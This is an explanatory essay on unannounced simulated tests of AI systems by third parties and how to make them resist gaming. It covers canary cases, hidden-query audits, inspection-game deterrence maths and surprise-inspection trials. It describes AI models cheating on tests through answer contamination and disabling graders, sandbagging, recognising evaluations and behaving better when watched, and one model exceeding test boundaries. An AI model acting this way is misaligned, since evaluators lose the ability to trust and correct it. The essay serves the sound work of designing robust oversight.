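# Unannounced Simulated Tests of AI Systems by Third Parties, and How They Resist Gaming

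## How an unannounced simulated test works

An unannounced simulated test checks how an AI system behaves when nobody has prepared it for inspection. The tester invents cases that look like ordinary use, decides in advance how a good system should handle them, and gives them to the system without revealing the test's timing or contents beforehand. The strict form also has a time limit, and anyone who games the test faces disqualification.

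The provider is the company that builds or serves the system. A third-party evaluator is a tester who is neither the provider nor its customer, such as a public institute, a non-profit, a university group or a regulator. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in other industries, that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company's audit of itself if the company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

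Medicine has used the same idea for decades. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* describes the "standardized patient", a person trained to portray a real patient, who typically arrives at the clinic unannounced and afterwards fills in a checklist on the practitioner's performance. The practitioner does not know that this patient is an actor. To test an AI system, a tester can type a script into a chat window instead of sending an actor.

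### An invented example: testing a health chatbot

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a health-advice chatbot triages safely, meaning it correctly separates people who need an ambulance from those who need a doctor today and those who can stay at home. The regulator's staff write sixty simulated cases, twenty for each level of urgency. A simulated case is an invented request, patient, user or task for which the evaluator knows the right response in advance. In one, a 58-year-old man complains of indigestion since lunch and mentions an ache in his left arm only if the chatbot asks about other symptoms. Several doctors independently write down the advice they would give in each case, and the regulator discards any case on which they disagree.

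*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a study of telephone triage at Dutch out-of-hours centres, prepared its cases in much the same way. The callers' scripts covered personal details, the medical problem, the caller's state of mind and answers to the questions the triagist should ask. A panel of general practitioners judged the scripts realistic and agreed that four of the seven cases called for self-care advice and three for an appointment the same evening.

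The regulator then opens accounts as any member of the public would, from ordinary phones and home connections. Using a special testing interface from the provider would be quicker, but the regulator would see only what the provider chose to send through it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that in a fairness audit, an auditor with a single interface and nothing to compare it with cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

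To the sixty cases the regulator adds ten canary cases. A canary case has an independently known answer, and its job is to reveal altered responses. Here the canaries are questions that volunteers have already put to the same chatbot from their own accounts, so the regulator knows what it usually replies. If the test accounts now get markedly better replies, the provider may be treating them specially. It may also have updated the chatbot, so the volunteers ask again on the same day. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use the word in this sense. ("Canary" has another meaning in AI testing, namely marked material in a test set that later shows whether a developer trained a model on it.)

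The test runs for 72 hours in a week that only the regulator knows. Because a chatbot's replies vary, each script runs three times, for a total of 210 conversations with the canaries. The regulator keeps every transcript. It set the pass rule before the test. The chatbot fails if it recommends staying at home in two or more of the three runs of any emergency case.

Two scorers compare the transcripts with the doctors' answers. In two conversations, the chatbot searched the web and found an old training page where the regulator had published the same script with its solution. The scorers discard those two runs and replace them with runs of a spare case. The canaries show nothing unusual. But the chatbot advises the man with indigestion to take an antacid in all three runs, so it fails the test.

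### What the evaluator withholds, and from whom

A test can be unannounced in several ways. The evaluator may hide the fact that a test will happen at all, its date, or its cases, and may hide these from the provider's management, its staff, or the model itself. The chatbot example works as follows, assuming the regulator's published rules promise one test every half-year.

| | That a test will happen | When | With which cases |
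|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Knows from the rules | Does not know the week | Has not seen the scripts |
| Staff | Know if management tells them | Might notice a cluster of new accounts | Could read the conversations as they come in |
| The model | May have descriptions of such tests in its training data | Has only the conversation to go on | May have a leaked case in its training data, or find one on the web |

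Most proposals for AI companies concern the top row. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use "unannounced" for reviews that a developer knows may happen within an agreed period, without knowing exactly when. They consider such reviews because a predictable schedule gives a company time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. The reviews would take place inside the company and require vetting, supervised devices and staff available at short notice, and they expect developers to be less willing to accept them voluntarily. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve regular unannounced inspections for the highest of their four levels of assurance, which they considered infeasible at the time of writing. A test through ordinary accounts avoids most of these difficulties but reveals far less.

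A test date can be random without being secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) separates the two by simulating a company that reports figures over twelve rounds, of which the auditor checks four chosen at random. If the company receives the list of four in advance, it can report honestly in those rounds and distort its figures in the other eight.

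An auditor can also announce the date and keep only the cases secret. In the protocol Godinot and colleagues propose, the provider knows that an audit is under way and must answer a large pool of questions. A cryptographic technique then lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without the provider learning which ones. The provider can still falsify answers, but it cannot target the ones the auditor retrieves.

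A model has no inspection calendar, so it can recognize a test only from cues in the current conversation. An evaluator who keeps the date secret from every employee of the company may still give the test away to the model by writing a script that no real patient would type.

### Two possible gamers

Gaming is any behaviour by a provider or a model that improves a test result without improving what the test is meant to measure, or that hides what the test would otherwise show.

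Changing a system's answers during an audit may cost the provider much less than repairing the system. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The chatbot's provider could do something similar by routing suspected test accounts to a more cautious model, or by having a doctor answer the chats for three days.

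A model can also game a test without anyone at the company intending it. A model cheats when it reaches the goal during a run by a step that is out of scope or forbidden. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, describe two forms of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, as the chatbot did with the old training page. In "grader gaming", it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the check its program was supposed to pass.

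Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test. It would make little sense in a triage test, where a good score is welcome, but more sense in a test of dangerous abilities, where a good score could delay a model's release.

A model can sandbag, or reserve any other behaviour for tests, only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports values above 0.7 for classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models. This is evidence that the models distinguish tests from ordinary use internally, but it does not establish that any of them behaved better when tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation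 that evaluates AI models, argues that a system capable of deception and aware of evaluations could appear benign during testing and behave differently once deployed.

A measure that stops the company from gaming the test may not stop the model, and vice versa. Even if the company doesn't know the date, the model can still detect the test from stilted wording in the scripts. More lifelike scripts address that problem but don't stop a company from identifying the regulator's accounts by their payment cards.

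The two kinds of protection sometimes conflict. An evaluator who tests through ordinary accounts has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows the model's internal activations or weights, and Apollo Research wants it because a model's awareness of a test may leave no trace in the text it produces. But only the provider can grant white-box access, so the provider then knows that an evaluator is at work.

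### What the time limit is for

The chatbot test lasted 72 hours, which left the provider little time to patch the system if anyone became suspicious. The regulator could also have required each reply within a minute, which would have made it hard to consult a specialist before answering.

Time limits also make results comparable. An AI system's score depends on its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control loop through which a model carries out a task) and its budget (the time, money, attempts or tokens it may use on a case; tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Scores from a chatbot that can search for ten minutes and one that must reply at once are therefore not directly comparable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a fixed budget, along with fixed tasks and scoring, for any controlled comparison between systems.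 *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI evaluations, lists the time, computing power and money available among the items to disclose.

Every scripted conversation leaves a copy on the provider's servers, where an engineer may read it or a later training run may include it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on test material without the auditor's consent. A company can keep that promise only if it knows which conversations are tests. A covert evaluator cannot identify them without ending the secrecy, so it has to finish quickly and assume that the scripts cannot be reused.

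### Three levels of disqualification

Disqualification means voiding a run or a result, or excluding a participant, because somebody or something gamed the test. These penalties are very different and require different evidence.

Voiding a run removes a single attempt, as the regulator did with the two web searches. It requires a transcript that shows the forbidden step, but no judgment about anyone's intentions. Voiding runs can still change a score substantially. OpenAI reports that METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, estimated roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 when it counted every success. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

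Voiding a result means the whole test no longer counts. If the canaries had shown that the test accounts were getting special replies, the regulator could not have known which of the other replies were genuine, so removing a few would not have helped.

Disqualifying a participant has consequences beyond the test. The regulator might withdraw the provider's certificate or exclude the provider from testing for a year. It would need good evidence that the provider was responsible, and a model cheating unprompted is not such evidence. The rules would also have to define "participant", since excluding one version of a chatbot is a much lighter penalty than excluding the provider, which will release the next version in a month.

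Testers need to decide beforehand whether a voided run is left out of the score or counts as a failure. If it is left out, trying to cheat doesn't lower the system's score.

### Seven conditions

The verdict on the chatbot is informative, and the test acceptable, only if the following conditions hold.

1. **The test-taker cannot recognise the case.** This covers the model and any person who might step in behind it. Recognition is hard to rule out by asking. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study that sent scripted patients to doctors on Chinese online platforms, no doctor voiced suspicion and the researchers put the detection rate at zero, but a doctor can suspect something and keep quiet.

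2. **The system tested is the one users get.** The model version, filters and tools all have to match. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and afterwards switches to a more accurate but potentially unfair one.

3. **The right answer is known and the scoring is sound.** Wrong reference answers, ambiguous prompts and marking criteria that demand something the task never mentioned would all break this condition.

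4. **There are enough fresh, representative cases.** Fresh cases are ones that the model has not met in training and cannot look up. Representative cases resemble the range of real use: sixty scripts about chest pain would tell the regulator almost nothing about feverish children.

5. **The time limit does not distort what is measured.** A chatbot that asks four sensible questions before giving advice could lose to a hastier one if the limit is a minute. In a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the highest budget tested.

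6. **Gaming can be detected, attributed and punished.** Someone has to notice it, establish whether the provider or the model was responsible, and have the authority to impose a penalty that matters.

7. **The simulated case harms nobody.** For human testers the danger is treatment they do not need. The simulated patients in *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, learned how to avoid injections, intrusive tests and taking medication. With AI systems that can act on other computers, the danger extends to outsiders. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

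## What theory says about secrecy, sample size and penalties

The regulator in the chatbot example wrote sixty cases. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a system mishandles a share f of all cases and the evaluator picks n cases at random. The chance that the system handles them all correctly is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, sixty cases have only a 45% chance of exposing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 cases.

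Running sixty scripts three times each gives 180 runs but still covers only sixty cases. A chatbot that gets a script right once will probably get it right again, so repeating the scripts helps measure how much its replies vary but adds little information about situations the scripts leave out.

### When the system recognises some of the cases

The figure of 299 assumes that the system treats every test case as ordinary use. If the system instead recognises some cases as tests and handles all of those correctly, the evaluator sees failures at the rate q × f, where q is the share of cases the system does not recognise. With q = 0.2, a true failure rate of 1% appears as 0.2%, and the evaluator needs 1,497 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The table gives other values of q for the same true rate. These numbers are calculated from invented rates, not measured on any system.

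| Share of cases unrecognised (q) | Failure rate the evaluator measures | Cases needed for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance that 299 cases show a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 598 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 14% |

Extra cases make the evaluator more likely to see a failure, but they do not correct the estimated failure rate. If the true rate is 1% and q = 0.2, a test of 10,000 cases would produce about twenty failures on average, and the evaluator would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate lies between roughly 0.1% and 0.3%. Adding cases reduces imprecision but not this bias, so a bigger test makes the wrong estimate look more trustworthy.

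An evaluator who knew q could divide the observed failure rate by it to recover the true rate, but q cannot be worked out from the test results. A system that fails 1% of the time and recognises 80% of the tests produces the same expected results as one that fails 0.2% of the time and recognises none, or one that fails 4% of the time and recognises 95%. To tell these systems apart, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of how each system behaves with real users.

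The assumption that a system passes every case it recognises is pessimistic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open language models, found only weak links between different measures of awareness, so a system may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If the system hid its fault in only half of the recognised cases, the evaluator would measure 0.6% and need 498 cases. However, the bias could be worse than the table suggests if the cases most likely to provoke a failure also look most like tests, as may well be true of blunt requests for something dangerous.

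### Two altered answers in four hundred

A provider can produce the same kind of bias by altering answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers it has to change to pass a fairness audit. The auditor compares how often a model gives a favourable decision to each of two groups, and the model passes if the two rates differ by no more than a set tolerance.

Take a bank's loan model and 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The model approves 120 of the 200 men (60%) and 98 of the 200 women (49%). The gap is eleven percentage points and the auditor tolerates ten. Each altered answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two altered answers are enough to pass. In general, the provider must alter at least

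(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up to a whole number. Small groups make gaming cheap. If only forty of the 400 applicants were women, a single altered answer could move their approval rate by 2.5 points, and one might be enough.

Doubling the audit to 800 applications doubles the minimum from two to four, but the provider still needs to alter only half a percent of its answers. And the share matters more than the number when the auditor relies on canary cases. With k canaries among n questions and m altered answers, Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching the provider at

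1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary, much as it stood for unrecognised cases above. A given canary reveals the gaming if the provider does not recognise it and happens to alter it, which has probability q × m/n. The provider escapes only if this happens with none of the k canaries. For 400 questions and q = 0.8, the value they use in their illustration, the formula gives these chances of detection:

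| Answers altered | 5 canaries | 10 canaries | 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 34% | 87% |
| 80 | 58% | 83% | over 99% |

A 95% chance of catching the provider that alters two answers would take 748 canaries, more than the number of questions in the audit. Recognition lowers the chance of detection here too. With twenty altered answers and fifty canaries, it falls from 87% to 39% if q drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

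The chatbot regulator mixed ten canaries into a test of seventy cases. If the provider had sent every test account to a special, more cautious model that answered everything differently, the canaries would almost certainly have exposed the switch. If the provider had altered its replies in only three of the seventy cases, the chance would have been 29%. Canaries therefore detect wholesale substitution reliably but often miss a few well-chosen changes. The formula also holds only if the auditor can recognize an altered answer, which is easy with a yes or no on a loan but harder with a chatbot whose wording changes from one day to the next anyway.

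### Hiding which answers count

Since adding canaries is expensive, Godinot and colleagues use a large question pool in their protocol to try to make the provider alter more answers instead.

The provider and the auditor first agree on a pool of questions. The provider then answers every question and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table of answers, so that any later change to the table can be detected. Next, the auditor picks a random sample of the questions and retrieves those answers one at a time. For each one, it sends an encrypted pointer, which the provider's server combines with the entire table but cannot read. The server returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can open. The server does the same work whichever answer the auditor wants, so the provider cannot tell which one was chosen. The auditor sees only the answers it retrieves, which matters to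 a provider that regards its model as a business secret. Retrieval is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds with a table of one gibibyte.

Suppose the bank must answer a pool of 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each group, with the same eleven-point gap, and the auditor secretly draws 400 of them. The bank can bring the gap in the pool down to the permitted ten points by altering ten answers. That is half a percent of the answers, the same share as before, so canaries are no better at catching it. But the bank can no longer be sure of passing, because the gap in a random sample from a pool exactly at the limit will exceed the limit about half the time.

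To pass reliably, the bank has to over-correct. The main theorem in the paper gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the pool.

The margin allows for chance variation in the auditor's sample. It is √(2 ln(4/δ)/s), where s is the size of the smaller group in that sample. For a 95% chance of passing and s = 200, the margin is 21 percentage points. This exceeds the ten-point tolerance, so the bank would have to shrink the gap below zero, which is impossible. The theorem therefore gives the bank no guarantee in this example.

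The bank could still pass, because the theorem rests on a deliberately cautious inequality. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 85 alterations, which would cut the gap in the pool to 2.5 points, would give the bank a 95% chance of passing. The bank would then be altering 4.25% of the pool instead of 0.5%, which raises the auditor's chance of catching it with ten canaries from 4% to 29%. The protocol therefore does help, but through the over-correction rather than the size of the pool itself.

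Godinot and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the effort that gaming requires. They prove a lower bound for the ordinary audit, where no provider can pass with fewer alterations than the first formula gives. For the hidden audit, they prove only that a certain number of alterations is enough. A cleverer or luckier provider might pass with fewer, so an auditor can't rely on that number as a minimum.

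Their experiments have a similar weakness, because no provider actually tried to deceive an auditor. They trained models on three datasets (credit-card clients, criminal-risk scores and hateful posts on social media) and considered seven combinations of dataset and protected group. In each, they set the tolerance at half the model's true gap, calculated how many answers a provider would alter in the ordinary and the hidden audit, and put those numbers into the canary formula. For race in the criminal-risk data, alterations rose from 39 to 156 and the chance of detection with fifty canaries rose from 68% to 90%. For language in the social-media data, where the smallest group made up about 8% of the pool, detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

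They report that hiding the questions often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but this follows largely from how they set up the comparison. In their published figures, the safety margin exceeds the tolerance in all seven combinations, so the theorem's target cannot be reached. They assume that the provider then removes the entire gap. This means altering twice as large a share of the answers as removing half the gap would, which doubles the chance of detection when the share is small. If the tolerance had been nine-tenths of the gap, the same assumption would have multiplied the altered share by ten.

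The protocol has other limits, some of which its designers acknowledge. If the pool does not resemble real use, a model can pass and still be unfair to real applicants. Letting the auditor put wholly private questions to an encrypted model would remove the need for a shared pool, but this is still slow and computationally demanding. Tests of frontier models face a further difficulty, because the protocol hides which questions count but not that they are test questions. Even if the auditor's choice is encrypted, a model that recognises the style of the pool can behave well on all 2,000 questions.

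### Secret dates and repeated audits

An auditor who returns year after year has to hide dates as well as questions. Burnat and Davidson study this with the simulated company that reports figures over twelve rounds. The auditor first fixes a policy for all twelve rounds. The company then fixes a complete reporting rule, using whatever the auditor has disclosed, and neither side changes its plan during the simulation. Because the simulation doesn't assign payoffs, it can't identify either side's best choice. It only shows how particular reporting strategies fare against particular audit policies.

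The simulation separates how the auditor chooses the dates from what the company knows about them. This gives three information regimes:

| What the company knows | A company that games on rounds it believes the auditor will skip |
|---|---|
| The rule and the actual dates | Never caught |
| The rule (four random rounds out of twelve), but not the dates | Caught in all thirty simulated runs |
| Neither, or a rule under which past results affect future dates in complex ways | Not simulated |

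Drawing audit dates at random doesn't create surprise if the company is told the dates. Burnat and Davidson also tested a draw that the auditor kept private, replacing the company that knows the dates with two simple alternatives. One overstated its figures by five percentage points in every round. The other guessed four dates and was honest only on those. The auditor caught both every time, the first at round 1.3 on average and the second at round 2.1 (counting from zero).

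The record is perfect largely because these two companies overstate so often. There are 495 ways to pick four rounds out of twelve, and the guessing company escapes in only one of them. A company that overstated in one round would escape two times in three, and one that overstated in three rounds would escape about a quarter of the time. With private dates, the risk of being caught rises the more often a company games the tests, but an occasional lapse is still not very risky.

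Even a perfect audit schedule fails if the company controls how much evidence the auditor gets. The auditor in the simulation allows for statistical noise, which is larger in small samples. When a report covers 1,000 people, the auditor flags any discrepancy above about 3.1 points. With 100 people, the threshold rises to 9.8 points, and a five-point overstatement passes even if the auditor checks every round. Requiring at least 500 people per report exposes the overstatement at the first audit, but it also flags an honest company that has only 100 users to report on. A provider that restricts an evaluator to a hundred queries would make overstatements hard to detect in the same way.

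A completed inspection also reveals something about the timing of the next one. The regulator in the chatbot example promised one test per half-year, so a provider that notices the test knows it won't be tested again until the next half-year begins. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this problem for an inspector who spreads a few inspections over many periods while the inspected party counts them.

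The smallest version has two quarters and one test. Suppose the company gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the regulator tosses a fair coin to choose the quarter, the company's best plan is to wait. Half the time the test comes in the first quarter, and the company can then cheat safely in the second, for an average gain of 1/2. The regulator does better to test in the first quarter with probability 1/3. The company then averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by cheating at once and also 1/3 by waiting. With twelve periods and four inspections, von Stengel's general formula gives a 29% probability of inspecting in the first period, compared with 33% for an even spread. The inspector should be less likely to inspect at the start than an even spread would imply, because an unused inspection can still deter later violations.

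This applies only if the company can tell that an inspection has happened. An evaluator who tests covertly and publishes nothing until the half-year is over avoids the problem, provided nobody at the company spots the test accounts.

### When a penalty deters

Mathematicians began studying inspection games seriously in the 1960s, when the US government wanted advice on verifying arms-control treaties. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field and treats inspection as statistical testing extended to cases where the person who produces the data may be trying to mislead the tester.

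The basic condition for deterrence takes one line to derive. Suppose gaming a test saves a company the amount G, which might be the cost of repairing its chatbot. The company gets caught with probability D and then pays a penalty P. On average gaming brings in G and costs D × P, so a company that cares only about money will comply if

D × P > G.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same balance for ticket inspections on public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of an inspection times the fine exceeds the price of a ticket. If a ticket is 3 euros and the fine is 60, the break-even point is inspecting 5% of passengers. He reports that the actual figures for Munich roughly satisfied this balance, but the city treasurer complained that fines recovered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason he gives is that habitual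 fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

Deterrence is easier if a company that is caught also loses what it gained. The condition becomes D × P > (1 − D) × G, the form Avenhaus uses for arms control. If the penalty is four times the gain, the detection rate must be above 20%, compared with 25% under the simpler condition.

Under these conditions, the weaker the detection, the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating. The bank that altered two answers in 400 faced a 4% chance of discovery with ten canaries, so by the simpler condition only a penalty of more than 25 times its gain would deter it. With the hidden pool and 85 alterations, the chance of discovery was 29%, and a penalty of about three and a half times the gain would be enough.

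Repeating the test raises the chance of detection, up to a point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's twenty controls and spots a defect in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of finding a given defect is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three. The three-audit figure assumes that an auditor who overlooks a defect in one audit has a fresh chance of spotting it in the next. If the 0.8 instead means that the auditor can never see a fifth of defects, the chance over three audits is 0.627, and no number of audits can raise it above 0.8. A model that reliably recognises a certain style of test would create this kind of blind spot.

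According to game theory, raising the penalty may not make up for weak detection, a problem that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses as the "paradox of penalties". If the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile, a heavier penalty lets it audit less often while keeping the company just as wary. The rate of violations then settles at the point where auditing is barely worth its cost, which depends on the auditor's own costs and rewards, not on the penalty. Laboratory experiments only partly support this. Inspectors inspect less when punishments are heavier, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts.

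The inspector can solve this problem by announcing its strategy and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. In the game von Stengel analyses, an inspector who commits to a randomised schedule can keep the inspected party compliant for as long as any inspections remain. A regulator therefore gains by publishing how often it will test and who will hold it to that rate, without revealing the dates. Keeping the rate secret helps it much less, because a company that doubts whether any tests will happen has little to fear.

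### How many of the disqualified are guilty

A test that sometimes accuses honest companies weakens deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees safety. Suppose an honest company gets penalised by mistake with probability A. It now expects to lose A × P even if it complies, and the condition becomes

(D − A) × P > G.

With a detection rate of 30%, the penalty has to exceed 3.3 times the gain if there are no false alarms, and four times the gain if the false-alarm rate is 5%. If honest and dishonest companies were equally likely to be accused, no penalty would deter anyone. Avenhaus reaches a similar condition but allows a false alarm to harm an innocent party less than a true detection harms a guilty one, which is more realistic if the innocent can clear their name.

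False alarms also mean that some disqualified providers are innocent, and the rarer gaming is, the larger their share. Suppose 10% of a thousand providers game the test, and the evaluator detects 80% of those who do and wrongly accuses 5% of those who do not. It catches 80 of the 100 gamers and accuses 45 of the 900 honest providers, so only 64% of the 125 it disqualifies are guilty. If just 1% of providers gamed the test and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, the guilty share would drop to 14%.

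Voiding a run on this evidence might be tolerable, but excluding a provider for a year is much harder to defend when there is more than a one-in-three chance that it did nothing wrong. If gaming occurs in 10% of cases and the evaluator detects 80% of it, the evaluator would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to below half a percent for 95% of disqualified providers to be guilty.

A second test is usually the cheaper option. If the evaluator disqualifies only providers that fail two independent tests with these error rates, it catches 64 of the 100 gamers and about two of the 900 honest providers, so about 97% of the disqualified providers are gamers. These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If a provider's good-faith update changed its chatbot's canary answers, comparing a second round of canaries with the same earlier answers will raise the same false alarm.

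Repeated testing makes it more likely that an honest company will be disqualified if one failure is enough. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, an honest company with ordinary statistical noise had about a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at each audit. Over four regularly spaced audits, 16.5% of honest companies triggered at least one. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm cut this to 4%, but it delayed detection of one fluctuating kind of gaming from round 2.7 to round 4.2 on average. A regulator that tests twice a year for five years at a 5% false-alarm rate will accuse 40% of honest providers at some point.

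### Assumptions behind the numbers

None of these formulas can set a fine or a sample size without values for D, G, A and q. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyses undisclosed inspections, backed by a fine, of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model. It assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant properties of that model and the share of data concerned. The regulator in the chatbot example does not know what a repair would cost the provider. Researchers have measured how well some models recognise tests, but a recognition rate from one set of scripts may not hold for another set, or for the provider's next model. This theory also does not establish how often companies game tests, and Burnat and Davidson say that their simulation provides no estimate of that.

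The theory also assumes that whoever decides to game the test bears the penalty. This fits a bank that falsifies its answers but fits a frontier model badly, because the model may cheat unprompted while the company pays the fine. The fine can still work indirectly by giving the company a reason to train and supervise its models differently. But the company can lower its expected fines either by making cheating rarer or by making it harder to detect. The deterrence condition treats the detection rate, D, as fixed, so an evaluator can't use it to predict which will happen. If cheating becomes harder to detect, D falls and the same penalty deters less.

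## Field experiments on surprise inspections and auditor independence

The models above assume that a company will exploit advance notice of a test and that the auditor will report honestly. Researchers can test the first assumption by giving notice to some organisations and not to others, and the second by changing who pays the auditor. Few have done either. Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues (2017), in *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, searched for studies of surprise visits in healthcare accreditation, where outside surveyors check hospitals against set standards. Four papers met their criteria, and only two of those reported trials comparing long notice with short notice or none.

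### A trial in Danish hospitals

In the stronger trial, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all thirty public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned eleven to announced visits and twelve to unannounced ones. To preserve the surprise, they gave every hospital a date for a closing meeting with its management and let it believe that the surveyors would come in the two days before. In the unannounced group, the surveyors arrived about three months early.

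Teams of one nurse and one doctor rated wards on 113 indicators in areas such as patient identification and safe surgery. The researchers had expected the teams to find shortcomings in 5% of ratings with notice and 10% without. The teams found them in 3.5% with notice and 4.0% without. After adjustment, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in surprise visits than in announced ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

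That interval excludes the five-point gap the trial was designed to find, but not a difference of a point or two. The 16,202 ratings also provide less information than the same number of independent ratings would, because they came from only 23 hospitals and ratings from the same hospital resembled each other much more than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. Surveyors gave the worst of four grades in 1.28% of surprise ratings and 0.90% of announced ones, but low grades were too rare to analyze separately.

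A bigger problem is that the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have decided to do nothing, particularly as many Danish doctors already resented the paperwork. The researchers had heard rumours of this but could not confirm them. The trial therefore shows that notice made little difference when nothing depended on the result, but not how a company would use the same notice if a bad result could take its product off the market.

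A smaller Dutch study, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), also found little difference in the faults inspectors detected. Inspectors visited nursing homes first without warning and later with warning. The surprise visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of the care residents received. Announced visits worked better for judging how a home was organised. Because the surprise visit always came first, a home could have fixed some faults before the second visit, and inspectors who had read the first report would have known where to look.

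The Dutch government made unannounced healthcare inspections the default from January 2015, but only 1,030 of that year's 2,700 visits were completely unannounced. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, a study of Dutch regulation, the inspectorate sometimes announces the theme of surprise visits planned for the coming months but not their dates.

### Where notice made a difference

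The other trial in Hinchcliff and colleagues' review was Australian. Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues (2012), in *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, gave twenty healthcare organisations and seven general practices two days' notice instead of the usual four months or a year. Overall ratings were similar to those from each organisation's previous survey, but more organisations fell below the threshold for accreditation. Scores dropped more on clinical standards than on administrative ones.

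This is weaker evidence than the Danish trial. All the participants had volunteered, and no comparison group received long notice at the same time, so any decline since the previous survey would look like an effect of short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia nevertheless made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals after a further trial in 2017.

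Hinchcliff and colleagues also describe a 1996 study in which inspectors paid surprise visits to a random sample of American childcare centres that had received an announced inspection within the previous six months. Centres that had done well did about as well again, while those that had done badly did even worse. Chance alone would tend to make the low scores improve, since they would partly reflect bad luck that was unlikely to recur. The result suggests that the weakest centres had used the notice to hide some of their problems.

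The largest differences come from Finnish food plants. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, compared 828 unannounced inspections with 2,929 announced ones. Inspectors found faults serious enough to impair food safety or mislead consumers in 16.4% of the unannounced inspections and 6.7% of the announced ones. The gap varied a great deal with what they were checking:

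| What the inspector checked | Serious faults, unannounced | Serious faults, announced | Ratio (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene in food storage | 5.0% | 0.6% | 9.2 |
| Staff work clothing | 0.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| Cleanliness of surfaces and equipment | 2.1% | 0.4% | 4.9 |
| Maintenance of the premises | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Sampling and the plant's own tests | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.2 |

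A manager can tidy a storeroom or hand out clean coats in an afternoon, but replacing a worn floor or producing months of missing test results takes much longer. Faults in keeping clean and less clean work apart don't fit this pattern as well. They were six times as common in surprise inspections as in announced ones, but Kosola and colleagues do not consider them obviously easy to correct.

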